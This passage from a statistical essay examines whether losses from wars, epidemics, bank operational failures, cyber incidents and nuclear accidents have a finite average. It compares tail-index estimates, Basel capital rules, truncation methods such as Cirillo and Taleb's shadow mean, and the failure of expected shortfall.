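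Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, used a shorter but more reliable record, the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, and counted only battle deaths. A power law with an exponent of 1.53 ± 0.07 fits the 51 wars above 7,061 deaths well. That exponent describes the probability density and is one higher than the tail index, which is therefore 0.53. Because the tail index is below 1, the fitted power law has no finite average. Mistaking 1.53 for the tail index would lead to the opposite conclusion. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, still use this estimate.

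The table compares the main results, using tail indices throughout.

| Data | Threshold | Events above it | α | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemics since 429 BC (Cirillo and Taleb) | 200,000 deaths | 25 | 0.62 | 0.38 to 1.66 |
| Epidemic intensity, 1600–1945 (Marani and colleagues) | 1 death per million people per year | 151 | 0.71 | 0.56 to 0.98 |
| Armed conflicts since AD 1 (Cirillo and Taleb) | 25,000 deaths | 331 | 0.67 | 0.57 to 0.80 |
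| Interstate wars, 1823–2003 (Clauset) | 7,061 battle deaths | 51 | 0.53 | 0.39 to 0.67 |

The two war estimates agree fairly well, although they measure different things. Cirillo and Taleb put the toll of the Second World War at 73 million, while Clauset puts it at 16.6 million. Cirillo and Taleb also combine wars between states with civil wars and the mass killings of Stalin and Mao. Clauset advises against including civil wars, because they have different causes and fewer of them become very large. Clauset and colleagues offer an explanation for the difference in size, based on yearly deaths from 1946 to 2008. They found that fighting in very large civil wars tends to die down, whereas wars between states remain at risk of escalating.

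All these estimates combine events from different periods, which would be misleading if war had become less dangerous. Clauset tested whether it had, using wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 between 1823 and 1939 but only five between 1940 and 2003. In simulations where the danger never changed, a period at least as long and peaceful as the second appeared 62% of the time. The danger may well have fallen, but he calculates that the peace would have to last about another century to be statistically distinguishable from luck.

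### Rescaling to today's population

Some researchers scale up old death tolls in proportion to world population growth. The world had about 240 million people during the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China and 7.2 billion in 2015, so the rebellion's estimated 13 million deaths become about 390 million, more than the Second World War's rescaled toll of about 228 million. Cirillo and Taleb warn that the original figure for the rebellion could be ten times too high, and rescaling multiplies any such error by 30.

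Clauset objects that dividing by world population assumes every person on Earth adds equally to the violence. On that assumption, doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. Corral similarly asks why deaths in the Plague of Athens should be compared with the world's population rather than Greece's. Dividing by world population also tends to make violence appear to decline over time, because the population has grown so much.

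Rescaling for population hardly changes the tail index, however. For Cirillo and Taleb's wars, it raises ξ from 1.50 to 1.59, with a threshold of 145,000 deaths. For conflicts since 1500, it raises ξ from 1.41 to 1.47. Corral's α for epidemics goes from 0.34 to 0.35. Death tolls in these lists differ by factors of ten thousand or more, while the population adjustment for wars is never much more than a factor of 40. The adjustment can reorder the largest events while hardly changing how quickly events become rarer as death tolls rise. In his later book, Taleb gives a wider range for wars after rescaling, with α between 0.4 and 0.7, which is still below one.

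### What counts as one war?

What counts as one war can matter much more. Historians group decades of separate campaigns under names such as the Mongol invasions or the Hundred Years' War, creating very large events that may never have been single wars. Cirillo and Taleb consider splitting anything longer than 25 years, but admit that 17 years would be just as defensible. To account for uncertainty, they draw each death toll at random from between its lowest and highest estimates. This barely changes ξ, but it doesn't address uncertainty about where one war ends and another begins.

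Other researchers separate events differently. Clauset and colleagues count renewed fighting as a new conflict if deaths have stayed below their minimum for more than a year. Marani and colleagues merge outbreaks of the same disease that overlap in time. They combine several plague outbreaks in seventeenth-century Europe, while Cirillo and Taleb list the plagues of Italy, Seville, Naples and London separately.

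Splitting every war into the same number of equal parts would make the events smaller without changing the tail index. Counting individual attacks, however, gives a different answer. *Explaining conflict violence in terms of conflict actor dynamics* reports density exponents of around 2.5 for single violent events in Colombia's armed conflict, which means a tail index of about 1.5 and a finite average. In *Patterns in conflict dynamics in Yemen and Syria*, most indices are between 1.5 and 2.5. Spagat, Johnson and van Weezel (2018), in *Fundamental patterns and predictions of event size distributions in modern wars*, found that power laws describe attacks in conflicts worldwide between 1989 and 2016.

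These results are consistent with the estimates for whole wars. A war's death toll is the sum of the deaths in its attacks, so it can have an infinite average even if the deaths per attack do not, provided the number of attacks is sufficiently fat-tailed. The average loss may well be finite for someone who insures a single building against attack, but a government that must pay for an entire war faces a much fatter tail.

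### Can more data settle it?

The narrow intervals for wars measure only the error from having a limited number of events, and they assume that the fitted curve is correct, so they don't settle whether war deaths have an average. A lognormal, which always has a finite mean, can also produce an estimate of ξ well above one if its spread is wide enough.

The next table shows how close the two curves for epidemics are. It gives the chance that an epidemic with at least 200,000 deaths exceeds a given higher death toll, using the parameters published by Cirillo and Taleb and by Corral.

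| Deaths | Share of the 25 recorded epidemics that reached this size | Generalized Pareto | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 72% | 63% | 56% |
| 10 million | 24% | 19% | 18% |
| 100 million | 4% | 4.8% | 4.3% |
| 1 billion | 0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

To tell the curves apart by counting epidemics with more than a billion deaths, we would need data on well over a thousand epidemics with at least 200,000 deaths each. The historical record contains about 25 that large. Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, likewise concludes that the available data barely cover the part of the tail where the models differ.

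Thin-tailed models are much easier to reject. If deaths per epidemic followed a normal distribution with the list's average of 4.9 million and standard deviation of 19 million, the Black Death would be seven standard deviations above the average, which should essentially never happen in 72 epidemics.

Choosing the lognormal would give a finite average, but not a much more useful one. Corral's fitted curve falls more slowly than a power law with an index of one until the death toll reaches roughly 5 billion, and more than half of its average comes from epidemics that would kill more people than there are in the world.

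## Do cyber and operational losses have a finite average?

Records of cyber and operational losses cover a much shorter period than records of wars and epidemics, but they contain thousands of events. These data have not settled whether the average loss is finite, because many of the estimated tail indices are close to one. That value is the boundary between a finite and an infinite average, so a small error in the estimate can change the answer.

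### Operational losses at banks

Operational losses come from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, give examples ranging from the $6 billion Société Générale lost through fraudulent trading to the $140 million in damage to Merrill Lynch's facilities after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

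*The modelling of operational risk* (Moscadelli, 2004) gives the best-known estimates. Moscadelli used more than 47,000 losses that 89 banks reported in 2002 to the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards. He pooled them into eight business lines and fitted generalized Pareto distributions to the largest losses in each. Chen and Wang report that his tail indices run from 0.7 to 1.2, and that six of the eight are below one, but only two significantly so at the 95% level. Cirillo and Taleb instead name three lines with an infinite average: corporate finance, trading and sales, and payment and settlement. The exact count hardly matters for a bank active in all eight lines, because its total loss has an infinite average if any one line does.

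If every true index were exactly one, two or more significant results out of eight would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. But that calculation assumes that the fitted curve is right, and two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston got a very different answer with another curve. Dutta and Perry, in *A Tale of Tails*, used American data from 2004 and a formula called the g-and-h distribution. It starts from a standard normal variable Z and turns it into a loss:

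X = a + b × [(e^(gZ) − 1)/g] × e^(hZ²/2).

The part in square brackets is a shifted and rescaled lognormal, and the last factor stretches the tail. Degen, Embrechts and Lambrigger (2007), in *The Quantitative Modeling of Operational Risk*, show that the tail index is 1/h. Dutta and Perry's values of h for whole banks were between 0.10 and 0.35, so the tail index is between about 3 and 10 and the average is finite.

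The two results conflict less than they seem to. Degen and colleagues prove that the g-and-h distribution approaches its power-law tail extremely slowly. For each size of loss, the next table gives the index of the Pareto curve that falls at the same rate as a g-and-h distribution with g = 2 and h = 0.2, both within Dutta and Perry's ranges.

| Share of losses that are larger | Matching tail index |
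|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.86 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.07 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.28 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.68 |
| Limit | 5 |

A power law fitted to the largest 5% of these losses would have an index of about one, even though their average is finite. Moscadelli's estimates could therefore arise under either model.

Dutta and Perry also preferred their model because it led to a realistic amount of capital, which was one of their tests. The test is sensible for a bank, but it provides weak evidence about the losses themselves, because a model with an infinite average is likely to fail it even if the model is correct.

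### Cyber losses

Researchers first studied cyber losses as a kind of operational loss. *Insurability of Cyber Risk* (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015) extracted 994 cyber cases from a database of operational losses. *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?* (Eling and Wirfs, 2019) also used such a database, and applied the generalized Pareto method to separate "cyber risks of daily life" from extreme ones. *Capital Requirements for Cyber Risk and Cyber Risk Insurance* (Eling and Schnell, 2020) fitted several distributions to past cyber losses to test insurance regulations. Chen and Wang give the tail indices from the last two papers as 0.6 to 0.7, well below one, where the mean is infinite. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) reports Hill estimates below one for losses between 2008 and 2020, largely regardless of business sector.

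Later estimates are higher. Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023), in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, separated malicious events, such as hacking, from negligent ones, such as system errors and accidental disclosures. They used two databases of financial losses since 2001. SAS OpRisk Global covers publicly reported operational losses above $100,000, and they searched it for cyber events using Eling and Wirfs's approach. Advisen covers cyber incidents of any size, more than 80% of them in the United States.

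To estimate the tail index, they ranked the largest losses and regressed the logarithm of (rank − ½) on the logarithm of size. The estimate is the slope with its sign reversed. They preferred this method to the Hill estimator, which gave values that were too low in their simulations when they chose the threshold automatically. The table gives results for one of their two threshold rules.

| Type of loss | Largest losses used | α | 95% interval |
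|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, malicious (Advisen) | 87 | 0.90 | 0.63 to 1.17 |
| Cyber, negligent (Advisen) | 34 | 0.64 | 0.33 to 0.94 |
| Cyber, malicious (SAS) | 67 | 0.97 | 0.64 to 1.29 |
| Cyber, negligent (SAS) | 43 | 1.15 | 0.66 to 1.64 |
| Other operational, malicious (SAS) | 127 | 1.05 | 0.79 to 1.30 |
| Other operational, negligent (SAS) | 353 | 1.11 | 0.95 to 1.28 |

Eling and colleagues conclude that cyber losses have an infinite average in most cases, but their intervals for losses in money don't support so firm a conclusion. Five of the six intervals include a tail index of 1, and the average is finite only above 1. The sixth is based on 34 losses. The choice of method can also reverse the answer. In the last row, the Hill estimator with a lower threshold uses 1,179 losses and gives an index of 0.85, with an interval of 0.80 to 0.90 that would rule out a finite average.

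The case for an infinite average is stronger for the number of records exposed. For the 572 largest malicious breaches listed by the non-profit Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, the tail index is 0.43, with an interval of 0.38 to 0.48. But a breach of twice as many records need not cost twice as much. If cost rises in proportion to the number of records raised to the power b, the tail index of the cost is 0.43/b. The average cost is finite if this index is above 1, which means that doubling the number of records raises the cost by less than about 35%.

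The index may also change over time. Using two-year windows, Eling and colleagues found that the tail of malicious financial losses became slightly thinner and the estimates more volatile, while the tail of negligent losses tended to get fatter. The number of malicious incidents grew exponentially over two decades, but the distribution of their sizes did not change significantly. More incidents raise total yearly losses but don't by themselves change whether the average loss per incident is finite.

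By contrast, *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) models the losses in registered cyber complaints as having an infinite variance but a finite average. Complaint datasets contain losses that victims reported, whereas public databases mostly contain losses large enough to attract attention.

More recent industry figures mostly describe typical losses. *Estimating Cyber Loss Magnitude*, a guide from the security company mnemonic, collects several from 2025. IBM put the average cost of a data breach at $4.44 million, down from $4.88 million a year earlier, and Sophos put the median cost of recovering from ransomware at $1.53 million. The 9% fall in IBM's figure is little reassurance, because even when losses have an infinite mean, their observed average drifts downward between record losses. IBM's average also leaves out the very largest breaches, so it would be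 fairly stable whatever the shape of the tail.

### Nuclear accidents

The costs of nuclear accidents appear to have a fatter tail than most of these losses. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024), in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, cite Marius Hofert and Mario Wüthrich (2012), who estimated a tail index of about 0.6 to 0.7, and Didier Sornette and colleagues (2013), who found similar results.

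There have been few large nuclear accidents, but it takes less data to show that an index is below one when the estimate is this low. The standard error of a Hill estimate is roughly α/√k, where k is the number of events above the threshold. For an estimate of 0.65, 14 accidents are enough for the 95% interval to exclude one. An estimate of 0.90, like the one for malicious cyber losses, requires more than 300 events. These numbers assume an exact power law. Nuclear costs are also uncertain, because Chernobyl and Fukushima account for most of the total and estimates of what each cost vary widely.

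Chen and colleagues caution that, however well an infinite-mean model fits, nobody can be certain that it generated the data.

### How the records distort the tail

Large losses are harder to hide than small ones, so public databases over-represent them and the estimated index comes out too low. Suppose that each doubling of a loss raises its chance of becoming public by 10%. The estimated index is then too low by log₂(1.1), or about 0.14, so a true index of 1.10 appears as 0.96 and a finite average looks infinite. Patrick de Fontnouvelle and colleagues tried to correct for this by modelling the size at which a loss becomes public as a random quantity. According to Leandri, who discussed their paper for the Bank of Italy, they found that the severity of large losses does not vary between business lines, which does not fit well with Moscadelli's range of 0.7 to 1.2.

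Eling and colleagues tested for the same bias using American laws that require firms to disclose data breaches. If firms had previously revealed mainly their largest incidents, the recorded incidents should have become smaller once the laws took effect. They compared the six months before and after each state's law and found no clear pattern. However, the laws require firms to disclose that a breach happened, but not what it cost. Only 5,789 of the 111,253 incidents in the Advisen data have a known financial loss.

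Secrecy about the worst losses makes the tail look too thin. Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 20/20 Xtreme* (2020) examined the 100 largest cyber incidents of the previous five years, which cost a reported $18 billion in total. According to Cybersecurity Dive, companies had disclosed only 27 of them in filings to the US financial regulator, and they often gave an upper estimate instead of an exact loss.

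A reporting threshold doesn't bias a power law fitted only to losses above it. But if an analyst fits a lognormal to the whole record as if no small losses were missing, the fitted tail is too thin, because the recorded losses are less spread out than the full set of losses. Chernobai, Menn and colleagues (2010), in *Estimation of Operational Value-at-Risk in the Presence of Minimum Collection Threshold*, study this problem for the databases that banks use to set their capital.

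Pooling firms of different sizes lowers the index, possibly by a lot. Chen and Wang note that firm sizes follow a power law with an index of about one. If losses are proportional to firm size, a pool drawn from many firms will also have an index of about one, even if no single firm has a fat-tailed loss. This is a plausible alternative explanation for the many estimates close to one. The pooled index is still relevant to an insurer that covers firms of every size, but it may greatly exaggerate the tail risk of any one firm.

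Inflation matters much less. Mixing old and new prices spreads the losses out, which lowers the tail index, but prices have less than doubled since 2001, while the losses differ by factors of many thousands. Correcting for inflation therefore barely affects the tail, as with adjusting war deaths for population.

The data's most serious gap is the absence of a truly system-wide event. The databases list losses by victim, so an attack that hits many firms at once appears as many separate losses. Merck and FedEx, two of the five companies in Cyentia Institute's list that lost more than $1 billion, were both hit by NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017. An insurer that covered both would have faced their combined loss. If the number of victims per attack is fat-tailed, the tail index for whole attacks is lower than the index for single firms, just as whole wars have a lower index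 than the attacks within them.

The same distinction applies to attackers who use AI. If AI only makes ordinary fraud cheaper, it adds more losses of familiar sizes without changing the tail index. If it lets one attacker exploit the same flaw in thousands of firms at once, the tail gets fatter, and an index estimated from past losses to single firms would not reflect the change.

### Why Basel abandoned internal models

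Under the Basel II rules of 2004, banks had to hold capital against operational losses and could calculate it in three ways. The simplest set it at 15% of gross income. The second used rates between 12% and 18%, depending on the business line. Under the third, the advanced measurement approach, a bank built its own model and held enough capital to cover a year's losses with 99.9% probability. According to Degen and colleagues, regulators hoped this freedom would lead to healthy competition between banks' modelling teams.

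Setting capital at the 99.9% level means using a few years of data to estimate a loss that happens once in 1,000 years. If a bank has on average one loss a year above €1 million, and these losses follow a Pareto distribution with tail index α, it needs roughly €1 million × 1,000^(1/α) in capital.

| α | Capital needed |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | €316 million |
| 1.0 | €1 billion |
| 0.7 | €19 billion |

All three values of α are within the range that Moscadelli estimated, yet the capital figures differ by a factor of 60. In *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk*, Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin had warned about the consequences of such models for risk management. Cirillo and Taleb borrow the phrase "one loss causes ruin" from them to describe a situation in which a single loss can use up a bank's entire minimum capital.

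Banks' actual models had the same weakness. *Boston Fed assess op risk models* reported Dutta and Perry's finding that different models could give materially different capital figures for the same bank. *Bank capital for operational risk* similarly describes the models as fragile, because small changes in the data could change the results dramatically. Operational risk typically made up 10 to 30% of a bank's total risk, so the instability affected a substantial part of its capital.

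The simpler methods also had problems. Moscadelli's estimates supported the 15% rate for banks as a whole, but the rates they implied for individual business lines varied much more than the official range of 12% to 18%. An analysis published by the European Banking Authority also found large differences between business lines at the 99.9% level and described the existing rates as inadequate.

By June 2016, Moscadelli (2016) was telling a conference of Italian bankers that the Basel Committee planned to remove the advanced approach and keep only one of its components, the collection of loss data. The Committee blamed the approach's complexity and the difficulty of comparing results between banks. In December 2017 it replaced all three methods with one formula:

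capital = BIC × ln[e − 1 + (LC/BIC)^0.8].

BIC, the business indicator component, is calculated from the business indicator, a measure based on the bank's income. It is 12% of the first €1 billion of the indicator, plus 15% of the next €29 billion and 18% of anything above that. LC, the loss component, is 15 times the bank's average yearly operational loss over the past ten years.

The formula still contains an average of past losses, which is unstable if the true average is infinite, but the power and the logarithm reduce its influence. A bank with a business indicator of €10 billion has a BIC of €1.47 billion. If it lost €98 million a year on average, LC equals BIC and the capital is also €1.47 billion. One additional loss of €5 billion during the ten years raises LC sixfold but the capital by only 79%, to about €2.6 billion. Ten years later the loss drops out of the average and the capital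 falls again.

Regulators may also ignore past losses by setting the multiplier to one, and the EU has done so for all its banks. Two EU banks with the same business indicator therefore hold the same capital against operational losses, even if their losses have different tail indices. The details took years to settle. Consultation on the EU's technical standards for the business indicator closed only in May 2024, according to the European Commission.

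## Does a maximum possible loss solve the problem?

Deaths and financial losses both have an upper limit, so their true averages are finite. A modeller can include this limit by choosing a truncation point H and ruling out anything larger. The model's average is then finite, but its value depends on H. Chen and Wang warn that bounding an infinite-mean model in this way can give inconsistent or misleading results.

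### The average of a truncated Pareto

The simplest method keeps the Pareto curve up to H, removes everything beyond it, and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add to 100%. For α other than one, the average is

αm/(1−α) × [(H/m)^(1−α) − 1] / [1 − (m/H)^α].

If α is below one and H is large, this grows in proportion to H^(1−α). In the running example, where α is 0.5, the formula reduces to √(mH), the square root of the product of the smallest and largest losses.

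| Running example | H = $1 trillion | H = $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $3.99 million | $4.00 million |
| 99% VaR | $8.3 billion | $9.8 billion |
| Average | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| 99% expected shortfall | $91 billion | $990 billion |

Raising H a hundredfold barely changes the median or the VaR, but it multiplies the average by ten and the expected shortfall by almost eleven. The losses beyond the VaR follow a truncated Pareto distribution that starts at the VaR, so their average is √(VaR × H). A regulator who used this expected shortfall to set capital would get a finite number, but the choice of H would largely determine it.

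The dependence on H weakens as α rises, with no abrupt change at α = 1. In the next table, the minimum loss stays at $1 million and only the tail index changes.

| α | Average, H = $1 trillion | Average, H = $100 trillion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1 billion | $10 billion | 10 |
| 0.7 | $145 million | $584 million | 4.0 |
| 0.9 | $27 million | $48 million | 1.8 |
| 1.0 | $14 million | $18 million | 1.3 |
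| 1.1 | $8.2 million | $9.3 million | 1.1 |

With a maximum loss, the dispute over the estimates for cyber and operational losses matters somewhat less, because the expected loss is finite whether the tail index is 0.9 or 1.1. But at 0.5 or 0.6, where the estimates for wars and epidemics lie, the expected loss depends heavily on the maximum.

A maximum also doesn't restore all the usual behaviour of finite-mean losses. For example, *Further Developments on Stochastic Dominance for Convex Combinations of Infinite-Mean Random Variables* (2025) shows that if the cap is high enough, spreading exposure across several capped losses can still raise the chance of a large total.

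### Three ways to impose the same maximum

Two modellers who agree on α and H can still get different averages. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, list three ways to cut off a Pareto tail:

- Remove the probability beyond H and spread it over the smaller losses, as above.
- Move all the probability beyond H to H itself, so that any larger loss counts as a loss of exactly H.
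- Squeeze the whole infinite tail into the space below H with a smooth transformation, which is their own proposal.

In the running example with H at $1 trillion, the three methods give averages of $1.0 billion, $2.0 billion and about $1.8 billion. The second average is double the first because the second method moves a 0.1% probability to H, which adds 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion. For any α below one and a large H, the second average is about 1/α times the first.

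Taleb and Cirillo object to the first method because the density drops abruptly to zero at H. They also write that it gives a higher average than their own method, especially when α is below one. But it gives a lower average in the running example and in the calculations for epidemics below.

### Cirillo and Taleb's shadow mean

The transformation works as follows. Let y be an epidemic's death toll, L a minimum toll, and H the world's population, which Cirillo and Taleb put at 7.7 billion. They define a "dual" toll

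z = L − H ln[(H − y)/(H − L)].

For tolls far below H, z is almost equal to y, so the Black Death's 137.5 million deaths become 138.7 million. As y approaches H, z goes to infinity. A toll of half the world's population becomes 5.3 billion, and a toll of 99% becomes 35 billion.

Since z has no upper limit, Cirillo and Taleb can fit a generalized Pareto distribution to it without contradiction, which gives their ξ of 1.62. The fitted distribution has an infinite mean, but they convert it back into deaths, which cannot exceed H, and take the mean of those. They call the result the shadow mean because it includes events that the data don't show.

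For epidemics with at least 200,000 deaths, they report a shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths, compared with a sample average of 13.9 million. Using the shadow mean for these epidemics raises the average for the whole list, including smaller epidemics, from 4.9 million to 7 million.

Their published estimates imply a much higher shadow mean, about 57 million. The formula uses the scale of the fitted curve, which they estimate at 1.17 million deaths for epidemics above the threshold. It gives 20.1 million only with a scale of about 0.21 million, which belongs to a version of the curve that describes all 72 epidemics. So 20.1 million is roughly the average for the whole list and should be compared with 4.9 million. On this reading, the sample average understates the model's average by a factor of four, not 1.5.

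Cirillo and Taleb scale war death tolls to today's population. For wars above a threshold of 145,000 deaths, they report a shadow mean of 36.9 million, about twice the sample average of 17.7 million. In his later book, Taleb uses a fatter tail (ξ = 1.87 instead of 1.59) and estimates that the shadow mean is three to four times the sample average.

They also tested how much H matters. Raising it by 25%, from 7.2 billion to 9 billion, increases the shadow mean for wars by 9.5%, to 40.4 million. They conclude that the exact population is unimportant as long as its order of magnitude is right. That is a fair defence of their value for H, but it doesn't test whether population is the right limit, or whether the tail approaches that limit as their transformation assumes.

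### Corral's objection

Corral disputes the second assumption. He argues that the transformation has no physical justification and that infinitely many others would serve equally well. To show how much the choice matters, he fixes the tail index at 0.62 and the population at 8 billion, and changes only how the tail ends. In the table below, a "taper" multiplies the Pareto density by an exponential that becomes important around the stated size.

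| How the tail ends | Average toll above 200,000 deaths |
|---|---|
| Taper at 80 million | 2.7 million |
| Taper at 800 million | 6.6 million |
| Taper at 4 billion | 12.5 million |
| Removed beyond 8 billion | 18.3 million |
| Cirillo and Taleb's transformation | 26.5 million |
| Everything beyond 8 billion moved to 8 billion | 29.9 million |

His figure for their transformation differs from both 20.1 million and 57 million because he uses a plain Pareto curve that starts at 200,000 deaths.

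The transformation gives almost as high an average as moving all the excess probability to the maximum, because it creates a spike in probability just below the maximum, where almost everyone dies. Corral shows that the density of y contains the factor 1/(H − y), which goes to infinity as y approaches H. Under the transformation, 31% of the epidemics that kill more than half of humanity kill more than 99% of it, compared with about 1% if the modeller simply removes the tail beyond H. Epidemics that kill more than half of humanity account for nearly half of the shadow mean, compared with about a quarter of the average under simple removal.

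Cirillo and Taleb have some reason to worry about the most extreme losses. In their article on wars, they point out that modern weapons could kill everyone, which no ancient army could have done. But the 31% is a by-product of using a logarithm to remove the upper limit. It isn't based on any evidence about weapons or diseases, and Corral is right to reject it as a description of real epidemics.

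But his tenfold range exaggerates the disagreement, because the lowest figure is hard to reconcile with the record. With a taper at 80 million deaths, the chance that 25 large epidemics would include one as deadly as the Black Death is only about 2%. The last three rows all leave the recorded range nearly unchanged, and their figures differ by a factor of 1.6.

Uncertainty about the tail index matters more than that. If the modeller removes the tail beyond 8 billion, the average is 40 million when α is 0.5 and 7.9 million when α is 0.75. Both values of α are well inside the 95% interval for epidemics.

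### Unsampled tails

Corral concludes that the lack of data on the far tail is a more fundamental problem than infinite averages, because without that data the modeller's choice determines the average. He considers it pointless to calculate an average under these conditions and recommends other measures of risk.

The running example supports him even when H is known exactly. Half of the average loss comes from losses above H/4, whatever H is. If H is $100 trillion, those are losses above $25 trillion, and each loss has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being that large. A record of 1,000 losses has a 90% chance of containing none of them, so an analyst with the right model and a finite average would still most likely miss half of the expected cost.

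Corral calculates that 72 epidemics have only about a 1% chance of including one with more than a billion deaths, the level at which most of his curves begin to separate. That estimate is too low. He extends the power law down to 1,000 deaths, which implies that about three of the 72 epidemics should exceed 200,000 deaths, but the list contains 25. Cirillo and Taleb's fit to those 25 gives a chance of about one in four. His conclusion still holds, because a single epidemic of that size would not be enough to choose between the curves.

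Estimating a maximum can take a lot of data, as earthquakes show. Seismologists measure an earthquake's size by its seismic moment, which rises about 32-fold with each whole step in magnitude. The moments follow a power law with an index of about 0.67, but the probability of very large moments must eventually fall faster than that, or the average moment would be infinite. *Time window to constrain the corner value of the global seismic-moment distribution* (Corral and Serra, 2019) examines a global catalogue that begins in 1977. By mid-2012 the catalogue contained 7,585 earthquakes above magnitude 5.75, the largest of magnitude 9.1. If the distribution is assumed to have a sharp cutoff, those data could not rule out any maximum above 9.1, however high.

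Adding the years to 2017, which brought no new record, narrowed the estimated maximum magnitude to between 9.1 and 10.8. Across that range, seismic moment still varies by a factor of about 350, and the average by a factor of about seven. If the record still stands at 9.1 in 2047, the range will shrink to 9.1 to 9.5, but if a magnitude 9.5 earthquake occurs before then, the upper end will be infinite again. Chile had an earthquake of that size in 1960, before the catalogue began.

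Seismologists can also estimate the maximum without waiting for larger earthquakes. The slow movement of tectonic plates builds up strain at a measurable rate, and over the long run earthquakes must release it. This fixes the average release, which depends on the maximum, so seismologists can work backwards from the average to the maximum. *Seismic Moment Distribution Revisited* (Kagan, 2002) used this method for plate boundaries and continental areas, and put the magnitude at which the tail bends between 8.3 and 8.8, close to the purely statistical estimates. After the huge earthquakes that began in 2004, *GEAR1 forecast* used the same principle to revise the estimates somewhat upwards, to between 8.9 and 9.6 for major subduction zones, where one plate slides beneath another. Pandemics, wars and cyberattacks have no comparable build-up from which to work out a maximum.

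### Which maximum can be defended?

To get the average right to within a factor of two, the modeller needs to know H to within a factor of about 2^(1/(1−α)). That factor is 4 when α is 0.5, about 6 when α is 0.62, and about 1,000 when α is 0.9.

The world's population easily meets this standard, and nobody disputes that it limits deaths. Corral objects that the real limit may be far lower. In physicists' models of spreading, the largest outbreaks often reach only part of the system, and their size grows more slowly than the population. He therefore expects the tail to bend well below 8 billion, but finding where would require the location of each death, which the historical lists don't give. The Black Death is evidence against a very low limit. By Cirillo and Taleb's figures, it killed about 35% of the people then alive, equivalent to 2.7 billion today.

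An insurer of buildings cannot lose more than the buildings in an area are worth, and sometimes the data show a smaller maximum. Albrecher and Beirlant (2025), in *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry*, examine yearly flood losses in Germany from 1980 to 2013. On a graph of the logarithm of loss size against the logarithm of rarity, a Pareto tail makes a straight line, but the 15 worst years bend below it. They estimate a maximum yearly loss of 0.28% of the value of the country's buildings. The estimate is based on only 34 years of data, and a bad enough flood would raise it, because the estimate can never be lower than the largest recorded loss.

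The tail can also fall below a power law gradually, without a sharp limit. Albrecher and Beirlant give the example of insurers inspecting the largest claims more strictly, which makes very large payments rarer than one would expect from the medium-sized ones. They model this by multiplying the power law by a factor that falls exponentially, much like Corral's taper.

The limit on financial losses is much less precise. The world produces roughly $100 trillion a year, but a catastrophe could destroy assets and reduce output for many years. If the loss includes deaths, the limit is far higher. At $10 million per life, the American figure that Weitzman used, 8 billion deaths come to $80 quadrillion. The average loss in the running example is $10 billion with a limit of $100 trillion and about $280 billion with a limit of $80 quadrillion. Weitzman's λ, which sets the worst possible welfare loss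 in his model, is uncertain in the same way.

**Insured limits.** A contract can set a maximum that is both exact and low enough to matter. Reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, usually pay the part of a claim between a lower and an upper limit. Albrecher and Beirlant show that the average payment is the area under the exceedance curve between those limits. Suppose a reinsurer covers the $9 billion above the first $1 billion of the running example's loss. Its average payment is $128 million if H is $1 trillion and $136 million if H is $100 trillion. Even if the loss has no maximum, the average payment is only $137 million.

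The reinsurer can therefore price this cover without knowing the largest possible loss, if the curve is right between $1 billion and $10 billion. Albrecher and Beirlant cite marine liability claims with ξ between 0.8 and 1.1, which may not even have an average. Insurers typically pass this tail risk to reinsurers for a negotiated premium.

An insured limit applies to one contract, but a single event can trigger many. Taleb and Cirillo point out that a reinsurer with many contracts on the same source of risk has a much higher combined maximum loss. A thousand cyber policies with a limit of $10 million each expose their insurer to $10 billion if one attack hits every customer. An insurer also need not tell its reinsurer how far a claim exceeded the upper limit, so records of capped payments provide little information about the tail above that limit.

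**Liability caps.** A law that limits what a company must pay for an accident works like an insured limit, making the company's expected payment finite and fairly insensitive to the far tail. The company's worth has the same effect, because its owners can lose no more than that. Neither limit reduces the damage. The victims or the government bear the loss above the limit, and in the running example that excess has an infinite average unless something else limits the loss. A company can justify using its liability cap as H in its own accounts, but a government that used the same H to set safety requirements would leave out most of the expected harm.

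## Which risk measures stay finite when the average does not?

If nobody can defend a maximum loss, an analyst can keep the unbounded model and change the risk measure. Expected shortfall is a common choice for extreme losses. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) suggests both VaR and expected shortfall for losses from AI, and notes that expected shortfall can give a clearer picture of catastrophic outcomes. But *Expected Shortfall Regression via Optimization* (2026) defines expected shortfall only for quantities with a finite mean. Expected shortfall also becomes unreliable well before the mean is infinite.

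### How expected shortfall fails

For a Pareto loss, expected shortfall is the VaR times α/(α−1), and the median of the losses beyond the VaR is the VaR times 2^(1/α). The table compares the two multiples.

| α | Average loss beyond the VaR | Median loss beyond the VaR |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × VaR | 1.4 × VaR |
| 1.1 | 11 × VaR | 1.9 × VaR |
| 1.01 | 101 × VaR | 2.0 × VaR |
| 1 | infinite | 2 × VaR |
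| 0.5 | infinite | 4 × VaR |

As α falls past one, the median loss beyond the VaR hardly changes, while expected shortfall goes from 11 times the VaR to infinity. Many estimates of α for operational and cyber losses are close to one. For negligent operational losses, Eling and colleagues' interval for α was 0.95 to 1.28, so expected shortfall could be anything from 4.6 times the VaR to infinity, while the median would be between 1.7 and 2.1 times the VaR.

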